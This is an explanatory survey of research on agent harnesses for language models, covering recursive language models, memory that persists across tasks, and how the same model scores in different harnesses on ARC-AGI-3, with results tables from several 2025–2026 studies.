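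A larger environment often contains more to do, although Zeng and colleagues describe the task as unchanged while the context grows. Small errors then add up. An agent with 99% accuracy per record would get all of 200 records right in only 13% of runs, even if context length had no effect on it. The benchmark therefore measures a mixture of long-context weakness and accumulated small errors. Both matter for long projects, but a better attention mechanism would help only with the first. The models tested also date from late 2025.

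All four models in the table did better when the agent could write programs that call the tools. Such a program loops through the pages of results, continuing past the first 100 products unless it is written to stop there, and gives the model only the final output. At the 128,000-token size, this raised GPT-5.2 from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek from 10.7% to 24.0%, with shorter runs for both.

### Recursive Language Models

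Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea to the prompt itself in December 2025. Their Recursive Language Model (RLM) is a harness that looks from outside like an ordinary model, taking in text and returning text. The main model, called the root, never receives the whole prompt. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The software starts a Python session and stores the prompt in it as a variable. It also adds a function that sends any text to a sub-model and returns the reply.
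2. The root model receives only a short description of the prompt, such as its length, its opening words and how to access the rest.
3. The root writes code. The code can print a passage, search for a word, cut the text into pieces, or run a loop that sends each piece to a sub-model and saves the replies in new variables.
4. The software runs the code and adds the code, plus a shortened version of anything it printed, to the root's context window.
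5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the code sets a variable named Final. The software returns the contents of that variable as the answer.

Zhang and colleagues contrast the RLM with a similar-looking agent that can also run code, search and call sub-models. That agent holds the whole prompt in its context window and writes its answer directly, so the window limits both input and output. It must also write out each sub-model request individually, which restricts it to a handful, whereas an RLM can send thousands with a loop of a few lines.

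Suppose the prompt has 5,000 survey replies and the question is how many pairs of people gave the same kind of reason. There are about 12.5 million pairs, but a model only has to classify each reply once. The root's code can send the replies to a sub-model in 100 batches of 50, store each reply's category, and count the matching pairs with ordinary arithmetic.

In the main experiments, GPT-5 was the root model and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about large codebases, and BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions about 1,000 documents. At depth 0, the root can write code but can't call sub-models. At depth 1 it can call them, and at greater depths the sub-models get Python sessions and sub-models of their own.

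| System | CodeQA (23K–4.2M tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6M–11M) | OOLONG (131K) | OOLONG-Pairs (32K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with keyword search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Coding agent, prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

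On the first two tests, most of the gain came from keeping the prompt outside the context window. An existing coding agent, OpenCode, did slightly better than the depth-1 RLM once the researchers put the prompt in a file. GPT-5's score of zero on BrowseComp-Plus means little, since the documents were more than 20 times the length of its context window. Sub-calls were decisive on the two OOLONG tests, where the answer depends on nearly every line. On all four tests, the depth-1 RLM also beat an agent that used compaction.

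Extra computation doesn't explain all of this. On OOLONG, the depth-1 RLM cost an average of $0.43 per question and GPT-5 alone cost $0.14, so they weren't compared at equal compute. But an agent that had sub-calls and kept the prompt in its context window cost $0.85 and scored only 40%. Costs vary a lot from run to run, because an RLM that isn't making progress can keep making calls. The two OOLONG tests are also small. OOLONG itself has 50 tasks, so a two-point gap is a single task, and the other test has only 20.

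RLMs can also help with long reasoning on short prompts, though not in every subject. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of many dependent steps, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as an RLM. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints on how to break the problems down, the RLM beat the plain model in every subject. Much of the difficulty was evidently in finding a good way to divide the work, and the researchers' hints did part of this for the model.

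The design needs a root model that programs well. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, did badly as a root until Zhang and colleagues trained it on about 1,000 successful runs by a model with 480 billion parameters. Its performance then rose by a median of 28%, and it approached GPT-5 on three of the tasks. Only Qwen3-8B had a harness in that comparison, so the result mainly supports the claim about the harness.

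### Deeper recursion

More depth helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs but hurt Qwen3-Coder, the 480-billion-parameter model, which is weaker at programming. Qwen3-Coder's accuracy on OOLONG was 48% at depth 1, 26% at depth 2 and 32% at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to syntax errors, which are more common in this model's code and which spread when the sub-models write code too.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) reran two of the tests with other open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and also tested depth 2.

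| Design | One needle, DeepSeek | One needle, Kimi | OOLONG, DeepSeek | OOLONG, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86.6% |
| RLM, depth 1 | 85% | 90% | 42.1% | 60.0% |
| RLM, depth 2 | 70% | 90% | 33.7% | 55.0% |

Going from depth 1 to depth 2 lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. The added depth also made runs much slower. DeepSeek found the needle in 3.6 seconds on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. In one depth-2 run, the system was asked about made-up "magic numbers" hidden in the text and instead returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training.

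DeepSeek's apparent gain on OOLONG, from 0% to 42.1%, is not reliable. According to Wang's notes, the model alone had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, so it scored zero. Some of Kimi's losses were also formatting failures, in which it returned a line of Python code instead of the answer. Wang ran each condition once, on 20 samples, so the drop from 85% to 70% is a difference of three samples. The OOLONG texts were at most about 65,000 tokens long and fitted in the models' windows, where an RLM is least useful. Much of the delay might also be avoidable, since Zhang and colleagues' software makes its sub-calls one after another and could run many of them in parallel. Even so, a harness that takes 25 times as long and does worse on an easy lookup is a poor default.

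### Why a shorter view can help

Recursion might have an advantage beyond saving space, because a sub-model can't be misled by text it never reads. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with small six-layer transformers trained from scratch. Their recursive model is simpler than an RLM and has no Python session. It opens a fresh context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer.

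The task was to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each step. In add(square(double(2)), 1), doubling gives 4, squaring gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. A full-record model was trained on the record of all the steps, and a recursive model on one subproblem at a time. Both were almost perfect on problems with records up to the maximum training length of 595 tokens. On records 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the recursive model scored 99.3% and the full-record model 24.5%. At three to five times the length, the recursive model scored 92.4% and the full-record model 10.1%, about the same as guessing a digit.

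Yang and colleagues prove that a model that reads the full record can imitate the recursive one with only a constant-factor increase in size. Isolating subproblems therefore brings little advantage on familiar kinds of problem. But the full record may also contain a shortcut, a simpler rule that fits the training examples. Yang and colleagues prove that if the model learns a rule simpler than any that fits the isolated subproblems, its answer to at least one subproblem from training must change when the surrounding text is removed.

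To test whether a model that sees the full record relies on shortcuts, the researchers planted some in the training data. In one case, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. When the researchers made the two differ, the full-record model's accuracy fell from 100% to 7.0%, and 92.7% of its answers were the planted value. The recursive model, which couldn't see that value when it gave its final answer, still scored 87.3%.

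This is clear evidence about a very favourable case. Each subproblem in an arithmetic expression can be solved without knowing where it came from, and the training data marked where each one began and ended. Large models also train on far more varied text, which makes any single shortcut less dependable. The result supports giving sub-models short, self-contained jobs where such jobs exist, but it doesn't show who would find the right way to divide a messy project.

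### When to use which

When a text fits in the context window, the best way for a model to look something up in it is to read it directly. This was faster and more accurate in Wang's tests, and the newest models seldom miss the item. It can still be expensive when an agent does it repeatedly, because the agent sends its history again with every call. Astra's standard price is $10 per million input tokens, with separate rates for cached text.

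Retrieval is the only practical option for the largest collections. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reading 6 to 11 million tokens with GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75, or about 25 cents per million. At that price, reading the 1.4 trillion tokens of MassiveDS would cost $350,000 per question. Retrieval works well if a few passages hold the answer and a query can find them. It works badly for counting or comparing across a whole collection, because it returns only the top few results.

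Recursion suits questions in which nearly every part of a long text matters and each part makes sense by itself, such as classifying thousands of complaints. It also requires a root model that writes code well. The methods combine well, since an index can narrow a large collection to a few million tokens and an RLM can then work through all of them. OpenAI has combined a long context window with search in Codex, its coding agent. An experimental feature lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search the earlier windows, because a summary can omit details such as why a fix failed.

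Retrieval and recursion both have the most trouble with texts whose parts change one another's meaning. A definition on page 3 of a contract may reverse the effect of a clause on page 90 that shares no words with it. A search for the clause won't return the definition, and a sub-model given only page 90 will misread the clause with no sign that anything is missing. A single model with both pages in its window could connect them. Usable context length, rather than advertised length, therefore still limits what a composed system can do.

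## Experiments on memory that lasts across tasks

A longer context window helps a system within one job, but only information saved outside it can help with the next. Researchers have tested whether saved text and programs help a system with fixed weights when it repeats a job, and whether they also help with new jobs.

### What a memory has to do

Suppose an agent learns that a council office counts only full-time wages. It has to decide that this is worth writing down, store it, and find it when the next question about wages arrives. It also has to revise the note if the office changes its practice, and discard it if the office closes. A mistake in any of these operations can produce the same wrong answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one failed.

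The memory can hold records of events, rules and facts, or programs. A record, such as a log of every query and its result, loses nothing, but it keeps growing, and the model has to search and interpret it. A rule or fact is short, but it helps only if the model attends to it, relies on it and applies it correctly. A program does the work itself, and the system can test it on old cases before reusing it. It fails when a detail written into it is no longer correct.

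Many current designs derive from two 2023 systems, MemGPT and Voyager. MemGPT, by Packer and colleagues, lets the model manage an outside store of text. In *MemOps*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite it as an example of a memory with explicit operations for reading, writing, updating and deleting. Voyager, by Wang and colleagues, is an agent that plays Minecraft and saves working programs in a collection of reusable skills. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) point out that designs of this kind assume the collection only grows.

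### Remembering a conversation

Most tests of memory ask questions about long chats. The two most widely used are LoCoMo, with 1,540 questions, and LongMemEval, with 500, according to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026). Some questions require facts from widely separated sessions, and some have no answer in the chats, so the system should decline to answer.

Hao and colleagues built the MemOps benchmark to test the operations separately. Its 2,006 questions cover 403 generated conversations in which a user states facts, corrects them, asks the assistant to forget some, or hints at preferences. In the easy version, the model reads only the relevant conversation, about 2,600 tokens. In the hard version, that conversation is split up among unrelated chats, about 61,000 tokens in all. The table shows accuracy overall, on corrected facts, and on questions about a sequence of changes.

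| Memory | All questions | Corrections | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversation only (GPT-4.1-mini) | 87.9% | 88.6% | 89.0% |
| Whole history in the context window (GPT-4.1-mini) | 79.8% | 82.5% | 72.7% |
| Retrieval of whole sessions (GPT-4.1-mini) | 84.5% | 82.1% | 78.5% |
| Retrieval of single messages (GPT-4.1-mini) | 61.8% | 51.9% | 44.4% |
| MemOS, which stores long passages | 78.5% | 80.2% | 72.9% |
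| Mem0, which stores short facts | 54.3% | 51.0% | 42.4% |
| Temp-LoRA, which trains the history into weights | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.3% |

Systems that stored longer passages did much better, probably because a correction makes little sense without the statement it corrects. Neither commercial memory service beat reading the whole history. Wu and colleagues cite a similar result from another benchmark, where keeping the full context outperformed several purpose-built memory systems.

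Models did not reliably discard information that the user asked them to forget, even when they had only the relevant conversation to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in this setting, but its leakage rate, which measures how often a model reuses such information, was 23%.

Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS. The researchers used a language model as the judge, and they attribute part of one odd result to its instability: a DeepSeek model did slightly better on the hard version. A system may also recall a fact when asked about it but fail to use it during a task. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) therefore scores the outcome of professional tasks, and each harness selects what to keep.

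### Remembering earlier attempts at the same task

An agent that gets several attempts at one task can carry information from each attempt to the next. In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?*, Li and Tao (2026) compared two kinds of such information. One is a reflection, which is short advice that a model writes after reading the whole attempt, for example that compiling in C failed and Python might work. The other is a list of facts, such as the names of the tables in a database. During the test, the agent received no feedback on whether an attempt had succeeded.

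On two sets of database questions, reflections increased the share of questions the agent solved at least once in five attempts, from 49.0% to 58.8% on one set and from 40.8% to 49.0% on the other. Each set had only about 50 questions, and neither gain was statistically significant. Reflections did produce statistically significant gains on two of three benchmarks when the agent used tree search, in which it explored several possible next steps and another model scored them. Li and Tao suggest that the scoring model filtered out bad advice. On one benchmark, reflections fixed six answers and spoiled none with tree search, compared with five fixed and two spoiled with five plain attempts. On another set, however, reflections spoiled more answers with tree search than with plain attempts, which doesn't fit that explanation.

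The content of the advice may matter less than it seems. On questions about a large knowledge graph, tree search did as well when each candidate step came with a record of the alternatives already tried as it did with reflections. Each method corrected the answers to ten questions, nine of which were the same. Testing only reflections would have made them look responsible for the improvement.

Saved facts made the agent faster but not more accurate. Runs on the database questions fell from about six steps to just under five, because later attempts could skip listing the tables. Runs on the knowledge graph fell from 8.9 steps to 6.6. Giving the agent both facts and reflections worked worse than giving it reflections alone, because it followed the written plan and ignored the facts. These results come from repeated attempts at the same question, with at most 89 questions per benchmark, so they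 don't show whether memory helps with a different question.

### A stream of returning puzzles

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested both kinds of benefit and compared written memory with changes to the weights. Its tasks are ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another, for instance by drawing diagonal lines from each coloured cell. The solver has to infer the rule from examples. Software can generate unlimited new grids for the same rule, so the solver can reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer.

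The experiment has four stages:

1. The system works through a stream of 200 puzzles with 25 rules, eight puzzles per rule. New rules keep arriving during the first half, and old ones return after gaps of up to 141 puzzles.
2. For each puzzle, the system sees a label that identifies the rule and a grid to transform. It can submit an answer, and learns only whether the answer is right, or ask for a demonstration, which is a solved example. Each wrong answer or demonstration costs one point, up to eight of each. An unsolved puzzle costs the full budget of 16 points.
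3. After each puzzle the system may save anything it likes. The next puzzle starts in a new conversation.
4. At the end, the researchers freeze the system and give it two tests of 100 puzzles. The seen test has new grids for the 25 familiar rules, and the held-out test has 100 rules that never appeared in the stream.

A good score could simply mean that the model was good at puzzles to begin with. Lenton and colleagues therefore ran each system again with its memory wiped before every puzzle, a control they call the reset. If the reset uses an average share U₀ of the budget and the system with memory uses U, the share saved is

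S = (U₀ - U) / U₀

A system that uses 30% of the budget where its reset version uses 40% saves 0.25. Zero means memory made no difference, and a negative number means it hurt. Savings on the seen test measure memorisation, and savings on the held-out test measure whether the system has improved at new puzzles.

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters, and GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger one. The simplest memory saved every demonstration the model had paid for and showed it again for free. A program library had the model write a Python program for each rule, kept the program if it reproduced the demonstrations, and ran it first when the rule returned. In other runs, an existing harness called prime-agent selected which notes to keep. Some of these runs included expert guidance to write, test, save and reuse a program for each rule. The researchers also trained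 Qwen's weights during the stream.

| What the system keeps | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.37 | -0.01 | 0.44 | -0.02 |
| A tested program per rule | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Harness notes | -0.01 | -0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Harness notes, expert guidance | 0.03 | -0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Updated weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | not tested | not tested |

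The figures for GLM's unguided notes combine three runs of the stream. On new rules, only GLM's unguided notes and the weight updates saved a measurable amount, and the weight updates saved far more. Tested programs were the best memory for familiar rules. With either model, the harness's own notes did worse than replaying old demonstrations.

### Why the notes failed on familiar rules

The saved files show that the main problem was retrieving notes. GLM wrote down a rule in words for every one of the 25 tasks, but prime-agent showed it at most six notes at the start of a puzzle and chose them before the rule's label appeared. For 154 puzzles, the rule already had a note, but that note was among those shown only 40 times. GLM solved all 40 of those puzzles, using 10.6% of the budget. On the other 114 it used 23.7%, about the same as with no memory.

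Lenton and colleagues also tested a commercial model, GPT-6 Luna, in three harnesses, and none of them saved a measurable amount as shipped. Prime-agent kept a note for later sessions only if the model marked it as global, and Luna never did. Hermes-agent reloaded its notes nearly every time, but they were mostly general advice about solving puzzles. Openclaw added a memory to the file that every session reads only after several searches had found that memory, and no memory met this requirement.

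Asking the harnesses to save more helped only where they could find the notes again. When asked, Openclaw wrote dozens of notes named after particular tasks and almost never opened them. The expert guidance specified where to save each program and instructed the agent to look there first. With that guidance, all three harnesses achieved savings of between 0.62 and 0.72 on familiar rules at Luna's highest effort setting. The software was already capable of useful memory, but a person had to work out a good procedure for using it.

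### The same teacher in text and in weights

The method that trained Qwen, called DAgger, works by imitation:

1. Qwen plays a puzzle in the harness.
2. For each situation that Qwen reached, GLM writes the reply it would have given. GLM also has a page of playing advice that Qwen never sees.
3. Software trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, to make GLM's replies more likely.
4. Qwen plays later puzzles with the updated adapter, and training continues on all the games so far.

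Qwen solved 13 to 26 of the 100 held-out puzzles per test before training, and 47 to 52 after the stream. It also showed no measurable forgetting of rules it had not practised for a long time, which is expected when training keeps returning to old games.

Lenton and colleagues then tried to pass on GLM's knowledge as text. GLM played the whole stream and left notes and programs for Qwen. When both models had the expert guidance, Qwen saved 0.34 on familiar rules and nothing on new ones. To rule out the possibility that Qwen was failing to find the right file, the researchers put all 71 of GLM's files, about 89,000 tokens, into every prompt. Qwen's saving on familiar rules rose to 0.64, about the same as with trained weights, but its saving on new rules was 0.02. Better retrieval would therefore have helped with familiar rules but not with new ones.

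The new rules shared basic operations with the old ones, such as shifting an object or filling cells, and a library of 160 small functions covers all the training rules. Lenton and colleagues told GLM to build its own library of reusable functions. It stored 75, but only one of them appeared in two different programs. They then gave GLM 131 functions from the real library, which it used on fewer than a tenth of the puzzles and which saved nothing. GLM had limited room to improve, because even without memory it solved about 96% of the held-out puzzles, and it still had to buy at least one demonstration to discover each new rule.

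The 0.29 for trained weights needs several qualifications. Qwen learned by copying a stronger model. When the researchers tried training it on the outcomes of its own games, it stalled after a few early wins. The training also used far more information than the files held, since GLM's training replies came to 21.3 million tokens, about 240 times as much. It took 263 hours of processor time on advanced AI chips and cost about $1,250, including GLM's replies.

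Part of the gain came from learning to operate the harness. Untrained Qwen often failed to write a readable action in the harness, and it solved fewer puzzles there than in a plain loop with no tools. On the held-out test, the trained version used 60% of the budget and untrained Qwen in the plain loop used about 73%, so the saving against that baseline was only about 0.17. Showing untrained Qwen the teacher's page of advice saved 0.09. The trained model still solved many more new puzzles than untrained Qwen did in the plain loop or with the advice, so learning to operate the harness and having the advice don't fully account for the gain.

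The models were also fairly small, and the puzzles came from the easiest of the benchmark's three tracks. All three researchers work at Unify, a company that builds agent systems, though none of the tested harnesses is Unify's. Some of prime-agent's skills, including one for reviewing its notes, failed to load in these runs. Repeating some of the games with the skills installed did not change the results by more than chance would explain.

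### What a strong agent keeps and throws away

Wu and colleagues studied stronger models on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions. Each game has several levels, and a new level can change the layout or even the way to win. The harness logged every action and its result. From one turn to the next, the agent kept only this log and its own scripts and notes. The researchers traced 4,786 scripts through 689 level changes in seven runs with three models.

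Scripts seldom lasted beyond the level they came from. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to scripts from an earlier level. The agent abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before a change of level. Most of the reused scripts contained hard-coded details of the current level, such as a 19 by 19 board, and broke when the board changed.

Knowledge often carried over from one level to the next. In one game, the agent rewrote its simulator for a new level, keeping five functions that described the rules of the game and replacing four that described the old layout. The model had to work out which parts of the saved script were general. Only the three runs with Claude Opus 5 reused or copied any code across levels. They each cleared at least 179 of the 183 levels, while runs with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model cleared between 34 and 42. How well an agent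 uses a memory apparently depends a great deal on the model.

Notes had the opposite problem, because the agent never deleted anything from them. In one game it described the player as two cells wide, "corrected" this to one cell, and then went back to two, leaving both versions in the file. It could settle such contradictions by checking the log. Rewriting the notes instead of only adding to them might not have been safer. Lenton and colleagues cite an experiment on similar puzzles in which a memory that the model kept rewriting helped at first and then got worse.

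The most damaging errors came from relying on facts that had been true on the previous level. In a game with mirrored controls, the direction that brought two markers together reversed at each of two level changes, and in all three Opus 5 runs the agent kept using the old direction after the first reversal. In two runs, the agent then rewrote its script so that it had to supply the direction as an input. On the next level, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, the agent only changed the stored value, and it made the same mistake on the next level.

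Wu and colleagues ran no version with the memory wiped, so their counts of how the agent used its files don't show how much the files helped. The agent also had no access to its files from other games, so the study covers learning within one game, where the old log remains available, rather than learning that lasts from one task to another.

### Can notes replace learning on the job?

Some people expect today's AI systems to transform the economy even if the models stop improving. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagreed in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025). He called continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, a huge bottleneck. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools with language models for his show. He argued that large companies were slow to adopt the models because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike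 work out of them, not because managers were too cautious.

Patel developed the argument in an essay reposted on a forum as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models skills such as using Excel. He noted that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software in advance. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

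Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was less sceptical in his reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. In his experience, once the technology is ready, a person has to work out how to make an AI do something only once, and the system can then repeat it indefinitely.

The results on familiar puzzles support Mowshowitz. After someone wrote expert guidance once, GLM's notes saved about three-quarters of the cost, up from a quarter. A lot of what a new employee learns is equally specific, such as where the files are and which wages to count, and can be written in a note. But real work is harder in one respect, because a system has to recognise for itself that today's problem is like last month's, whereas Continual-ARC labels each rule.

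Patel's argument is stronger for systems working without guidance, which mostly failed to save the right things or find them again. Their notes also helped little with unfamiliar puzzles. An employee who has handled 200 cases, by contrast, is usually better at the next unfamiliar one. But the held-out test is severe, because its rules differ from the old ones more than a new client's accounts differ from the last client's. How far written memory can replace learning on the job depends on how much of that learning applies only to cases that recur.

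Lenton and colleagues' weight training isn't learning on the job in Patel's sense either, because it required a stronger model to imitate, and a frontier model has none. The training did work better with more varied experience, since the saving on new rules rose to 0.40 when Qwen trained on two users' puzzles.

These experiments give little support to the composition claim, because saved files mostly reduced the resources needed for repeated work and did little to make a fixed model better at new work. Lenton and colleagues expect harnesses to become thinner over time and to serve mainly to collect experience for training the model.

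## The same model tested in different harnesses

The most direct test of the harness claim is to run the same model in two harnesses. Any difference in score must then come from the surrounding software, the amount of computation or chance. Several groups ran this test in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions on which Wu and colleagues traced a coding agent's notes and scripts. A player has to discover the rules by trial and error, so a harness that loses what the model has learned should noticeably lower its score.

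### The games and the score

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, created the benchmark and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them completed it.

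The score measures how few actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the level scores (h/a)², with a small allowance for beating the baseline. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels the weights add up to 21, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%.

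Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can do any amount of reasoning, coding or tool calling without lowering its score, so a better score may just reflect more computation. Costs have to be compared separately.

ARC Prize originally wanted no special harness in its official results. It had hired researchers to design harnesses around three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on all of the public games. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. A harness can evidently contain a strategy that helps in some games but not in others.

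### What the Standard harness leaves out

The official setup, now called the Standard harness, is deliberately plain. Before each move, it sends the model the earlier boards and the model's visible replies, but not its private reasoning. It invites the model to include any notes for later moves in its reply. Once the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness truncates it by dropping the oldest part.

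In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, two of the company's staff changed both of these policies for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their harness kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it used compaction instead of truncation. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as many output tokens. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.)

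Output dropped when the model's earlier reasoning was retained because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. Without that reasoning, it had a record of its moves but not of the plan behind them. Retaining the reasoning let it think less before each action and follow a strategy for longer.

OpenAI has an interest in this result, since it sells the model and ends the post by recommending its own programming interface. It also reports only the combined effect of the two settings. But the gain is hard to attribute to extra computation, because the model wrote much less. More importantly, OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised. The Standard harness took away something the model had learned to rely on, so part of the gain came from restoring it.

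### GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses

ARC Prize ran a similar comparison itself when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the second setup the Provider Adapter harness. It uses the context-management features the model's developer designed. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, neither harness gives the model code execution or other tools by default. The table shows results on the semi-private games at each reasoning-effort setting, with the cost of the whole run rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

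| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

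The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at max effort to 81 points at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered, and even the run without private reasoning scored 96.7%. In the Standard harness, more effort generally raised the score a lot. More reasoning before each move seems to have partly made up for the loss of earlier reasoning.

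One result doesn't fit this pattern. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. It may have done more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which that harness keeps. Chance may also have played a part, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once.

The better harness, the Provider Adapter, was cheaper at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort, runs with the Provider Adapter were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. The best run still cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. At max effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

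These tests are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own because ARC Prize ran them on games that are not public. They support the harness claim for a frontier model without relying on extra spending. But both harnesses are composed systems under the broad definition used for compound AI, and the winning harness did better by preserving the model's own reasoning, with no search engine, database or second agent.

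### When forgetting does damage

The effect of truncation should depend on what the harness drops. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tested this with artificial tasks. He works at Microsoft but published the study as his own work. In each task, the model sees a fact, or clues from which it can derive the fact, early in a series of routine steps. Much later, it must use that fact to choose among ten options, so a random guess is right 10% of the time. In half of the tasks, the model can look the fact up again by taking an extra step.

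Lencevicius ran 200 versions of each kind of task with GPT-6 Luna, a cheap reasoning model. One harness kept the full history, and the other kept only the latest 24,000 tokens, which no longer included the fact. The table shows the number of correct answers for facts the model had seen directly.

| | Model can look the fact up again | Model can't look it up |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
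| Truncated history | 200 of 200 | 15 of 200 |

Truncation did not reduce Luna's accuracy when the model could look the fact up, but lowered it by 92.5 percentage points when it couldn't. That drop is expected, since the model had no way to reach the fact. The lookup result is more informative, because Luna detected that the fact was missing and fetched it in every episode. Claude Haiku 5.5, from a different company, did the same. When the fact could not be recovered, Haiku declined to choose any option, whereas Luna guessed.

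This distinction helps explain why results on truncation vary so much. A programming agent that loses a file's text from its context can usually open the file again, which wastes a step. A model that loses a conclusion it reached by reasoning and never wrote down has nothing to reopen. An ARC-AGI-3 player is mostly in the second situation, because it learns the rules from its earlier moves and the game doesn't state them anywhere.

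Notes and summaries recovered some of what truncation lost. Adding one sentence that invited the model to carry information forward raised Luna's score from 7.5% to 28.5% on the facts it couldn't look up. Its notes contained the fact in only 21.5% of episodes, but it answered correctly in all of those. A harness that combined this invitation with summaries of older turns succeeded in 92% of episodes when the model had derived the fact itself, but in only 43% when it had been shown the fact. Summaries apparently keep conclusions better than details whose importance isn't yet clear, though Lencevicius treats the comparison between derived and shown facts as exploratory.

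The truncated runs also cost Luna's user 2.9 to 4.0 times as much as the runs with full history, even though they used 10% to 16% fewer tokens. Providers give a large discount on text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and dropping the oldest turns changes that beginning. With full history, 94% of the input qualified for the discount, compared with 48% for the truncated runs.

### Splitting the gap into its parts

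Lencevicius then tried to find out which feature of the Provider Adapter matters on ARC-AGI-3. He ran Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, on four public games in four configurations:

1. The Standard harness, which truncates the history and invites notes.
2. The same harness with a summary in place of the dropped turns.
3. The second configuration without the invitation to take notes.
4. The Provider Adapter, which summarises old turns and also returns the model's earlier reasoning to it, but doesn't invite notes.

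| Game | Standard | Summaries and notes | Summaries only | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| SB26 | 5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R11L | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| CD82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Mean | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

The gap between the first and last columns is 63 points. Switching from truncation to summaries added 54 points, or 86% of the gap. Removing the invitation to take notes then subtracted 27 points (-43%), and returning the model's reasoning added 36 (57%). These shares depend on the order in which Lencevicius made the changes. Summaries with notes came within 9 points of the Provider Adapter, which suggests that notes and retained reasoning partly serve the same purpose, keeping the model's conclusions available to it, though no configuration had both.

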